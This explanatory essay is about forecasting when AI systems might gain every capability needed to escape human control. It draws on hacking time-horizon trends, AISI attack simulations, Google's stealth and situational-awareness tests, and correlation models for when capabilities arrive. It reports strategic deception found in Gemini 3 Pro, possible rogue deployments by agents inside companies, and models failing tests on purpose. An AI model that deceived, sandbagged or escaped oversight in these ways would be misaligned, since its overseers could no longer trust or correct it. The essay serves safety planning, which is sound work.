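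If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 96.3% success rate per step would give a 30% chance of completing the attack, and a 98.4% rate would give a 60% chance. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. The steps are surely not equally hard, so this only illustrates how small gains in reliability can compound over a long chain.

Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%, so the gap between the two models could be luck. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI does not take the results as evidence of what the models could do against defended systems, and plans to add active defences to its tests.

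A model can do well on tests of single hacking skills and still fail tests of whole attacks. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges that tested one skill at a time, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 newer challenges that required a complete attack from start to finish.

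Multiplying the success rates would give roughly that result. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 10 to 200 attempts, so a score of 11 out of 12 doesn't mean the model was 92% reliable. A model that succeeds at each skill one time in five will solve nearly every single-skill challenge under that rule, but it would complete five such skills in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. A forecaster who took the single-skill score as a sign that the threshold was close could have predicted a date that was far too early.

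AISI and Google used different models and tests, so their results don't form a trend, but they do show that models can go from solving parts of a task to sometimes completing all of it. AISI also notes that its strongest results came from a later version of a model it had already tested, and that such a jump can happen without a new release.

### Whether people would see it coming

Forecasters disagree over whether a steep rise like this would give any useful warning. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, objected in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its argument relied on a sudden jump in ability. He argued that if progress is gradual, there will be a crucial period when AI systems are around human level but not far beyond it. People could then study these systems and use them to help align or control a slightly stronger generation, which could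 help with the next.

Thezvi answers that the book doesn't rely on a jump, and that even what people call "slow" progress is remarkably fast. On this view, humanity will get plenty of clear warning signs but effectively one try. Thezvi grants that a period of years, or even months, with roughly human-level systems could help a lot if people used it well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long that period would last and how people would use it.

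The dispute predates the book. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth in retrospect, once people know what to graph, but not to those living through it. A later Astral Codex Ten post covers researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that progress will be continuous but that AI will go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

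An argument for sudden danger made in early 2026 is fully compatible with gradual progress. On this view, an underlying quantity, such as coding skill, can rise steadily while the ability people care about, such as doing most of a programmer's work, seems to appear all at once. Coding agents went from somewhat useful with Claude 3.7 in February 2025 to transforming the work of many programmers with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and no single model between them was a breakthrough. If hacking, persuasion and AI research abilities each arrive this way, and all depend on the same general intelligence, AI could acquire the whole set with little warning.

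Chess is the neatest example. Engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win about nine games in ten against a computer, and ten years later to lose nine in ten. (By the Elo formula, a swing that large takes a gain of about 760 points, which is 15 years' worth at 50 a year. Either the engines improved faster in that decade or the swing took longer.)

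But chess also shows that a sudden change can be predictable. Anyone with a chart of engine ratings in 2000 could have forecast the decade in which computers would overtake grandmasters, because the Elo formula converts a rating gap into expected results, though people who only watched the games might have been shocked. Nobody has a formula that converts time horizons into the chance of an AI escaping control, so the warning would be less precise, but a chart of the right quantity would still help.

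The lagging capability is the right one to chart. In the three-capability example, someone who measures judgement sees a horizon of 2 hours in month 16 and 4 hours in month 24, and knows that one doubling remains before it reaches its threshold. Someone who follows only the software trend sees it cross its threshold in month 8, and then nothing terrible happens for two years. People could easily conclude from those two years that the threshold was alarmist, shortly before the last capability arrives.

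This makes MacAskill's case stronger where people measure every required ability. But those who expect sudden danger argue that there are probably dangerous abilities nobody tracks, which seems likely given how much the published lists of required capabilities differ. Failed attempts could partly make up for this, because a system with a 3% chance of completing a five-step route fails about 30 times for every success, and each failure is a warning if someone notices it.

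Fast progress could remove much of this advantage even if it stays smooth. MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, it could deliver three to five years' worth of progress in one year. At that rate, the 13-month rise from 3% to 59% would take about three or four months. Companies might need longer than that to agree on what the data meant.

Defenders of the book also argue that tests on a system that can't yet escape may not reveal how it will behave once it can. A better chart could warn people that the last ability is about to arrive, but they would still have little evidence about whether the system will behave well once they have to rely on it.

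### Safety arguments from a missing capability

The latest-date rule is reassuring in one way, because a system that clearly lacks one of the abilities a route needs can't complete that route, however strong its other abilities and whatever its intentions. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. In the example, a developer could make this argument in month 20, when software and hacking are both well past their thresholds but judgement is still at about 3 hours.

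Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, makes this reasoning company policy. It defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of these levels and none of the lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm, because it should then lack the abilities that the harm requires.

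For example, Google DeepMind evaluated models for stealth and situational awareness in 2025. The researchers argued that a model acting against its developer would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, the routes to harm they thought most important. The stealth tests measure whether a model can pursue a hidden objective without raising suspicion, and the situational awareness tests measure whether it can work out relevant facts about its own setting and use them.

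Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven situational awareness challenges, and Google concluded that it lacked the necessary abilities. Outside testers had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", so the model's behaviour alone was not reassuring. Google's experts judged that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

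Google called this approach exploratory in 2025 and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The April 2026 framework adds a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness together. A model reaches that level when, without extra safeguards, Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, had not reached any tracked or critical level. By Google's assessment, the abilities missing at the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report had still not appeared nine months later.

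This result is less comforting given METR's finding that agents inside four companies, including Google, could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. Both findings can be true, because starting a deployment that engineers could find and shut down takes less ability than significantly undermining human control, but the difference may be small.

An inability argument can fail if the harm could happen without the missing capability. Google's argument about stealth, for example, covers three kinds of sabotage but would not cover the passive kind of loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions. An inability argument can also fail if another system or a person supplies the missing capability, as described in the previous section.

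The tests could also underestimate what the model can do. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for its simulated attacks and still expected them to do better with more. A model could also fail on purpose. This is a particular problem for tests of stealth, because a model that is good enough at hiding its abilities could hide its skill at stealth. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a check for awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance.

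Even a sound inability argument holds only until the missing capability arrives. The August result applies to the Gemini 3 models, and Google had to assess Gemini 4 Argon separately. In the example, the argument holds equally well from month 1 through month 31, then fails in month 32. A developer who waits for the argument to fail before building safeguards will have none ready when it needs them.

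Google's framework deals with this by setting "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, so that a model triggers a warning before it could reach a critical level between assessments. The size of the margin depends on how fast the capability grows:

alert level = threshold ÷ 2^(warning time needed ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer tests judgement every 4 months and needs 8 months to prepare safeguards, so it wants 12 months' warning. If the judgement horizon doubles every 8 months and the threshold is 8 hours, the alert level should be about 2.8 hours. Capability D has the same threshold but its horizon doubles every 2 months, so its alert level would be 7.5 minutes. D's horizon is already 20 minutes, so the developer must start on safeguards now to finish about a month before D crosses its threshold. Waiting for the next test, 4 months from now, would make the safeguards almost 3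 months late. Google allows for more frequent tests or lower alert thresholds if rapid progress makes its safety margin too small.

Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google's framework accepts the risk of wide or high-risk use only if safeguards such as monitoring reduce that risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

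## How correlation between capabilities changes the forecast

When the arrival dates of capabilities are uncertain, the date by which all of them have arrived tends to be later than the latest of their expected dates. Suppose an escape route needs two capabilities, each equally likely to arrive in month 12 or month 36, so each has an expected date of month 24. If the arrivals are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that both come in month 12 and the route opens then. There is a three-in-four chance that it opens in month 36, so its expected date is month 30.

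That six-month delay assumes that the two capabilities arrive independently. If the same cause made both early or both late, the route would open in month 12 half the time, and the expected joint date would be month 24 again. If one always arrived early when the other arrived late, the route could never open before month 36. A joint forecast therefore needs the correlation of crossing dates, which measures how strongly the capabilities tend to arrive early or late together.

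Project planners call the delay merge bias because it arises where parallel lines of work merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from GAO, which audits US federal programmes for Congress, gives the example of a project that can finish only after both an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. A third test with the same chance cuts it to 22%.

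GAO gives the real example of a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone depended on 57 lines of work. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance of being met on time.

PERT, a scheduling method from the 1950s, does not account for merge bias. It finds the path with the longest expected duration and treats that path's finish as the project's finish. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project in which this would have led a manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias is considerable when parallel paths have similar expected durations and large variances. A forecaster who uses the lagging capability's expected date as the joint date makes the same mistake.

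### Five equally uncertain dates

Suppose a route needs n abilities, and each crossing date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every pair of dates has the same correlation ρ. For ρ between 0 and 1, each date is then the mean, plus some luck that all the abilities share, plus some luck of its own:

date = μ + σ√ρ × shared luck + σ√(1−ρ) × own luck

Shared luck and own luck are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shared luck moves every date by the same amount, so it has no effect on which ability comes last. The last ability is simply the one with the highest draw of own luck. If c is the average of the highest of n draws, and v is its variance, then:

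expected joint date = μ + σ√(1−ρ) × c

variance of the joint date = σ² × [ρ + (1−ρ) × v]

For five abilities, c is 1.163 and v is 0.4475. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 12 months, which means about a two-thirds chance that any one ability arrives within a year of its median date. (The median and the mean of a normal distribution are the same.)

| Correlation ρ | Expected delay after the shared median | Standard deviation of the joint date | All five by the median | All five a year or more before it | At least one missing two years after it |
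|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 months | 8.0 months | 3% | 0.01% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 10.2 months | 17% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 months | 11.7 months | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 months | 12.0 months | 50% | 16% | 2% |

Correlation makes the joint date earlier and more uncertain, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will give a date that is too late and be too confident in it. The error is worst for early dates. The chance that all five abilities arrive at least a year before their median dates is about one in 10,000 if the dates are independent, but one in 12 if their correlation is 0.9.

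Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 brings the expected joint date forward by only about four months (from 11.7 months after the median to 7.6), which is small compared with the 12-month standard deviation of each capability's date. Uncertainty about ρ matters far more at the early end of the forecast, which is more important to anyone who needs safeguards ready in time.

The delay grows slowly as the list of required abilities gets longer. c is 0.564 for two abilities, 0.846 for three, 1.163 for five and 1.485 for nine, the length of Shevlane and colleagues' list. If the dates are independent and σ is 12 months, going from five abilities to nine adds less than four months. This assumes the extra abilities have the same median date as the others. An ability expected much later would become the lagging capability and delay the joint date much more.

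Using a single ρ for every pair is also a simplification, because software skill and hacking skill probably have more in common than either has with judgement. If four of the five abilities always arrived together and the fifth were independent of them, the route would behave as if it needed two abilities, and the delay would be 6.8 months instead of 14. The delay depends roughly on the number of separately uncertain dates, which can be far smaller than the number of abilities on the list.

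### When one ability is well behind the rest

Equal medians are the case in which correlation matters most. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for two normal dates with any means, standard deviations and correlation, and approximations for more than two. Let the later-expected date have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the other m₂ and s₂. Then:

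a = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

α = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ a

expected latest date = m₁Φ(α) + m₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α)

Here a is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates, and α is the expected gap divided by a. Φ(α) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below α, which is also the chance that the ability expected last does come last. φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α. The next table gives the expected delay beyond the median date of the ability expected last, again with σ at 12 months for both dates.

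| Gap between the medians | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 months | under 0.1 months |
| 24 months | 0.6 months | 0.1 months | practically zero |

When the median dates are 24 months apart, the forecaster can ignore correlation and use the later date. In the earlier three-capability example, judgement arrives 22 months after hacking, so correlation would hardly move the joint date. When the medians are equal, the forecaster needs at least a rough estimate of ρ.

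Whether the gap between two capabilities' dates is large depends on how uncertain both dates are. Suppose judgement has a median of month 24 and a standard deviation of 6 months, while persuasion has a median of month 18 and its date is independent of judgement's. If persuasion's standard deviation is also 6 months, the expected joint date is about 1.2 months after judgement's. If it is 18 months, the delay is 4.9 months, and there is a 38% chance that persuasion arrives last. Poorly measured abilities can therefore delay the joint date even when the best guess puts them early. This qualifies the earlier advice to spend spare research time on the lagging capability, since an ability with a very uncertain date may be the one that arrives last.

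### Scores that rise together

The ρ in these formulas is a correlation between errors in forecast dates, which is different from the best-known correlations in AI, those between test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, even in other categories.

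Test scores can rise together even when forecast errors are independent, because newer models are better at everything. The 0.73 correlation between test scores therefore doesn't justify putting 0.73 into the formula for five abilities, which would cut the delay from 14 months to about 7. Suppose hacking horizons double every 4 months and judgement horizons every 8 months, for five years. Each new model departs from each trend by about one doubling, and the two departures are independent. Across models released evenly over those years, the logarithms of the two horizons would have a correlation of about 0.88, but learning that hacking was ahead of its trend would not help a forecaster predict judgement.

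Epoch AI similarly warns that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models released so far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Several studies have looked for a single quantity that explains models' benchmark scores, much as psychologists look for general intelligence behind people's results on different tests. They use factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few hidden factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations that all had results on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of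 the variance the benchmarks had in common.

Zhu then tested how much of this factor reflected the passage of time. Release date alone accounted for about half of the factor's variation. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate that change precisely, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a comparable adjustment for model size, which Zhu reports lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

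A general factor therefore seems to survive these corrections, but it is weaker and doesn't explain everything. Using linear methods, which fitted best, Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis somewhat better than a single index did. The reverse was true for methods based on decision trees. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the pairs of major benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so a single low value is weak evidence.

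Even a corrected correlation shows only whether a model that is unusually good at coding for its date is also unusually good at mathematics. A crossing date depends on the best systems at each ability, and progress in those systems could be linked even if individual models specialise. If one company's models were strong at coding and weak at mathematics, and another's were the reverse, the two abilities would be negatively correlated across models, but a shortage of chips could still delay both.

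The direct way to estimate ρ is to forecast several abilities, wait, and check whether the errors go in the same direction. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used historical data to compare forecasts for many technologies with what happened. The errors fitted a Student distribution, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does. Over longer periods, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted. A similar record for separate AI abilities would be short, because most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, and a surprise that affected several abilities at once would count as a single event.

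### Shared causes and separate ones

Without such a record, forecasters have to reason from what drives each ability. Computing power is the clearest shared cause. Developers train one large model for many kinds of work, so a shortage of chips or a much larger training run would probably move many crossing dates in the same direction. Better training methods can do the same. AI research acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing part of the research, could become another shared cause.

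These causes make the dates correlated, but how strongly depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

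The "Claudiness" of the title is slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, which accounted for about half the variance, the next-largest pattern in Epoch AI's data separated models that were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this pattern, and Anthropic had focused on agentic coding. If coding skill carried over fully to mathematics, that focus should have made the models excellent at mathematics too. Epoch AI treats the pattern as only borderline significant and says it is not strong evidence.

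Crossing dates could still be correlated in a contingent world, because the money for all the separate efforts comes from the same few companies. If investment fell, progress might slow on every ability at once. But one ability could also stall alone, for example from a lack of training data, and work on one could take researchers and computing power from another. This competition makes correlations negative. If every pair among five abilities has the same correlation, it can't be lower than −0.25, and at that value the delay in the first table would rise from 14.0 months to 15.6.

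The best evidence that progress on different abilities can change speed together comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of four measures published in April:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools

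Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later ones. The Capabilities Index, the METR horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for these three was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and is two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best.

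Forecasts that extended the old trends before reasoning models appeared would have been too late on three measures at once. The formulas need this kind of correlation between forecast errors, but this is only one episode, and the three measures partly overlap. FrontierMath and a mock olympiad test count toward both the Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, so those two would tend to speed up together whatever happened elsewhere.

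Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and a program can check answers in them automatically, thousands of times an hour. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. No program can check a decision to abandon a research project in the same way, because it may take months to find out whether the decision was a good one. Epoch AI therefore thinks the acceleration may be less general than its headline result suggests.

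WeirdML complicates this explanation because it consists of programming tasks with measurable results. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the settings that recent training has concentrated on. If that is right, even two programming abilities can improve at different rates when only one resembles the training tasks. The evidence is thin, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

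The date when all the needed capabilities are in place could depend more on which of them can be checked automatically than on the average correlation between them. Suppose an escape route needs hacking and judgement, each is four doublings from its threshold, and each doubles every 8 months, so both should cross in month 32. If a new training method doubles the pace of both from now on, both cross in month 16. If it speeds up only hacking, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded, hacking crosses in month 16 but the route still doesn't open until month 32. Forecasters who see software, mathematics and hacking accelerate together could easily and mistakenly conclude that every capability is accelerating. Judgement, persuasion and the ability to avoid detection are harder to score automatically, and one of them may well be the last capability a route needs.

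The evidence supports a high correlation among abilities that developers can train against automatic checks. A model that reasons better about code may also make better plans, and the general factor suggests that some of the improvement carries over. But the evidence is consistent with almost any correlation between checkable and uncheckable abilities, from weakly positive to strong, so a forecaster should try several values of ρ.

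### Shared shocks and the normal distribution

Trying several values of ρ is still not enough, because two sets of dates can have the same correlation but very different chances of all arriving early. People in finance learned this from credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) treated each borrower's time until default as an uncertain date and measured the correlation between those dates. Forecasting crossing dates is a very similar problem, since a forecaster may have a reasonable range for each date but little idea how to combine them.

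Li's solution was a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Li's numerical examples use a normal copula, which links the default dates the way jointly normal variables are linked. One example is a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. With a 10% default rate and a 10% interest rate, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together.

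The contract depends on the earliest of five dates, and correlation makes the earliest date later. The same applies to loss of control, because the danger date is the earliest of the routes' joint dates. If two routes have the same expected joint date and a standard deviation of 12 months each, the earlier one should open 6.8 months before that date when they are independent, but only 2.1 months before it at a correlation of 0.9. Correlation between the abilities within a route makes the danger date earlier, while correlation between routes makes it later. Shared causes such as computing power have both effects, so a higher ρ doesn't always mean an earlier danger date.

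Rating agencies and banks widely adopted the normal copula, which became notorious after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) explains its main flaw. Defaults cluster in a crisis, but the normal copula has no tail dependence. This means that, for any correlation below 1, if one variable is extreme, the chance that another is equally extreme shrinks towards zero as the threshold for "extreme" becomes stricter.

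They illustrate this with 5,000 simulated pairs from a normal copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula. Both sets had a correlation of about 0.7, so the correlation alone could not distinguish them. Both members of a pair were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the normal pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the arrival dates of five abilities have the same median, a standard deviation of 12 months and a correlation of 0.5, and there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that brings all five forward by two years. A forecaster who fits a normal model to these dates, matching the mean, the standard deviation and the new correlation (about 0.63) exactly, will estimate about a 0.5% chance that all five arrive at least two years before the original median. The true chance is 1.7%,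 about three times as high. For any single ability, the model gives 6% and the true chance is 7%, so checking the abilities one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

The formula for five dates at the start of this section is also a normal model and has the same weakness. It draws shared luck from a bell curve, in which large surprises are rare, whereas the arrival of reasoning models was a jump followed by a faster trend. Donnelly and Embrechts recommend using normal models alongside others that allow extreme events to cluster, and they note that investors who had tested their prices this way might have avoided many of the worst products. They also reject the popular claim that the formula used to price those products caused the crisis, and say its misuse was at most part of the cause.

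Correlation changes the forecast joint date most when it makes capabilities arrive early together. A route to escape opens early only if every capability it needs arrives early, and a shared breakthrough is the most likely way for that to happen. Leaving out a shared delay, such as a long interruption to the supply of chips, distorts the forecast less, because one slow capability is enough to keep the route closed.

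## Time-horizon trends in separate domains

The examples so far used invented horizons and doubling times for hacking and judgement. Researchers have measured real ones for some abilities, but with different tests, success rates and limits on how much work the AI can do, so forecasters can't put the numbers straight into the formulas. After software, hacking has the best data. The estimates for computer use and driving date from 2025. Researchers have tested judgement but haven't estimated a horizon for it, and developers score abilities such as persuasion in ways that don't involve time.

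### Hacking

AISI has a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses the models' success rates to calculate a time horizon at 80% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes.

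In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. For a threshold five doublings away, that revision shortens the wait from 40 months to less than 24. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months over the same period, so the hacking and software horizons were growing at nearly the same pace.

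Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had few tasks hard enough for these models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely. A model that could solve only 80% of all hacking tasks of that length would still have about a one-in-four chance of being able to solve all six that AISI happened to pick.

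AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time but also makes them look weaker than they are.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking with the help of ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours at 50% success. When Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a budget of ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study.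 The larger budget alone added about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured since 2024.

An AI trying to escape might well have a large token budget. When AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens in other tests, runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Forecasters should therefore use the time horizon measured with a large budget, unless the escape route they are considering leaves the AI with almost no money or computing power.

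Longer tasks also need many more tokens. The Decoder reports that AISI compared token use with human working time across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Agents used millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. If that pattern holds, AISI's token limit should stop most agents at tasks of about an hour. But Mythos Preview finished tasks of eight hours or more within the limit, so either the newest models need far fewer tokens or those tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests.

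AISI's and Lyptus's horizons agree fairly well despite their different set-ups. If AISI's 16-minute horizon from September 2025 kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 30 minutes by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026. Lyptus's three-hour horizon at 50% success would be a little under 40 minutes at 80% success, assuming the same five-to-one ratio as in METR's software data.

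An earlier estimate found a similar doubling time but a much shorter horizon. Peters (2025) used five benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes in June 2025, doubling roughly every 5 months. At that pace, the horizon would still have been under 20 minutes in early 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Peters used single-shot tests, which may have understated what the models could do, and some of the gap could be a real acceleration.

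At the pace Lyptus measured, its time horizons would have reached about 10 hours on the small token budget and about 35 hours on the large one by December 2026. Both figures could be too low. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A doubling time can't be estimated from one network, but forecasters whose hacking threshold is "breaks into a better-defended network without help" could reasonably treat that threshold as crossed.

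### Computer use and driving

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) compares software with other kinds of work, using nine existing tests for which many models had published scores. Some of these tests gave only an overall percentage for each model. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks, and calculated the time horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut always gave a result within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

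In spring 2025, the 50% horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every 2 to 6 months. For computer use, where a model operates a website or a desktop, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly 2 minutes. They were growing at a similar pace, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slowing.

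The human completion times behind these figures were often rough. For OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, METR took the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For a 180-minute mathematics exam, it estimated how long a student should spend on each question.

Trouble with mouse clicks may partly explain the computer-use gap. METR notes that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. A better way to click could close that part of the gap much faster than the trend suggests. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure directly, so clicking was probably not the whole explanation.

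Forecasters shouldn't treat the gap as current. A 2-minute horizon in March 2025 would grow to about 20 minutes by November 2026 with a doubling time of 6 months, about an hour with 4 months, and 34 hours with 2 months. All three doubling times are within the range METR found in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, lists computer use among the model's improvements over Claude Opus 5, but its summary doesn't express the improvement in hours of human work. Measuring one recent model would narrow the range of possible horizons far more than refining the old data.

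Weak computer-use skills could delay an AI's escape if the AI has to buy servers through a website, for example, but they matter much less if the AI can rent servers with a few lines of code.

### Judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models design new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's researchers score the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

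Models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". This may be because METR's bar is lower than usefulness, or because the press summary is too harsh. Either way, judgement is improving, and the best models are still close to the bar.

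These results rest on very few tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release evaluation and used five tasks. One of them, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and the philosophy task in the November update may well draw on the same data. A model could do badly on one or two such tasks for reasons that have little to do with judgement, such as proposing a sound design that METR had already tried but not published.

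Two ratings a year apart show the direction of progress but not a doubling time. If models took a year to go from "clearly below" to "borderline above", they might take another year to become reliably good, but nobody knows whether the two steps are equally hard. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist due to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but thinks the tests need much more work.

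METR's results therefore can't replace the invented figures for judgement in the earlier example (a half-hour horizon that doubles every 8 months). Forecasters can instead set the threshold in METR's terms, such as "clearly above the bar on most evaluation designs", and give a wide range of dates for reaching it.

### The measured inputs side by side

A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Domain | Who measured it | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time | Longest task in the test |
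|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 50% | about 40 hours | 3.6 months | longer than in METR's earlier tests |
| Hacking | AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; much longer for newer models | 4.7 months, perhaps faster since | 12 hours |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research, early 2026 | 50% | about 3 hours, or 10.5 with more tokens | 5.7 months | – |
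| Hacking | Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | 5 months | – |
| Science questions and mathematics contests | METR, 2025 | 50% | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | – |
| Computer use | METR, 2025 | 50% | about 2 minutes | 2 to 6 months | – |
| Driving | METR, 2025 | – | – | 20 months | – |
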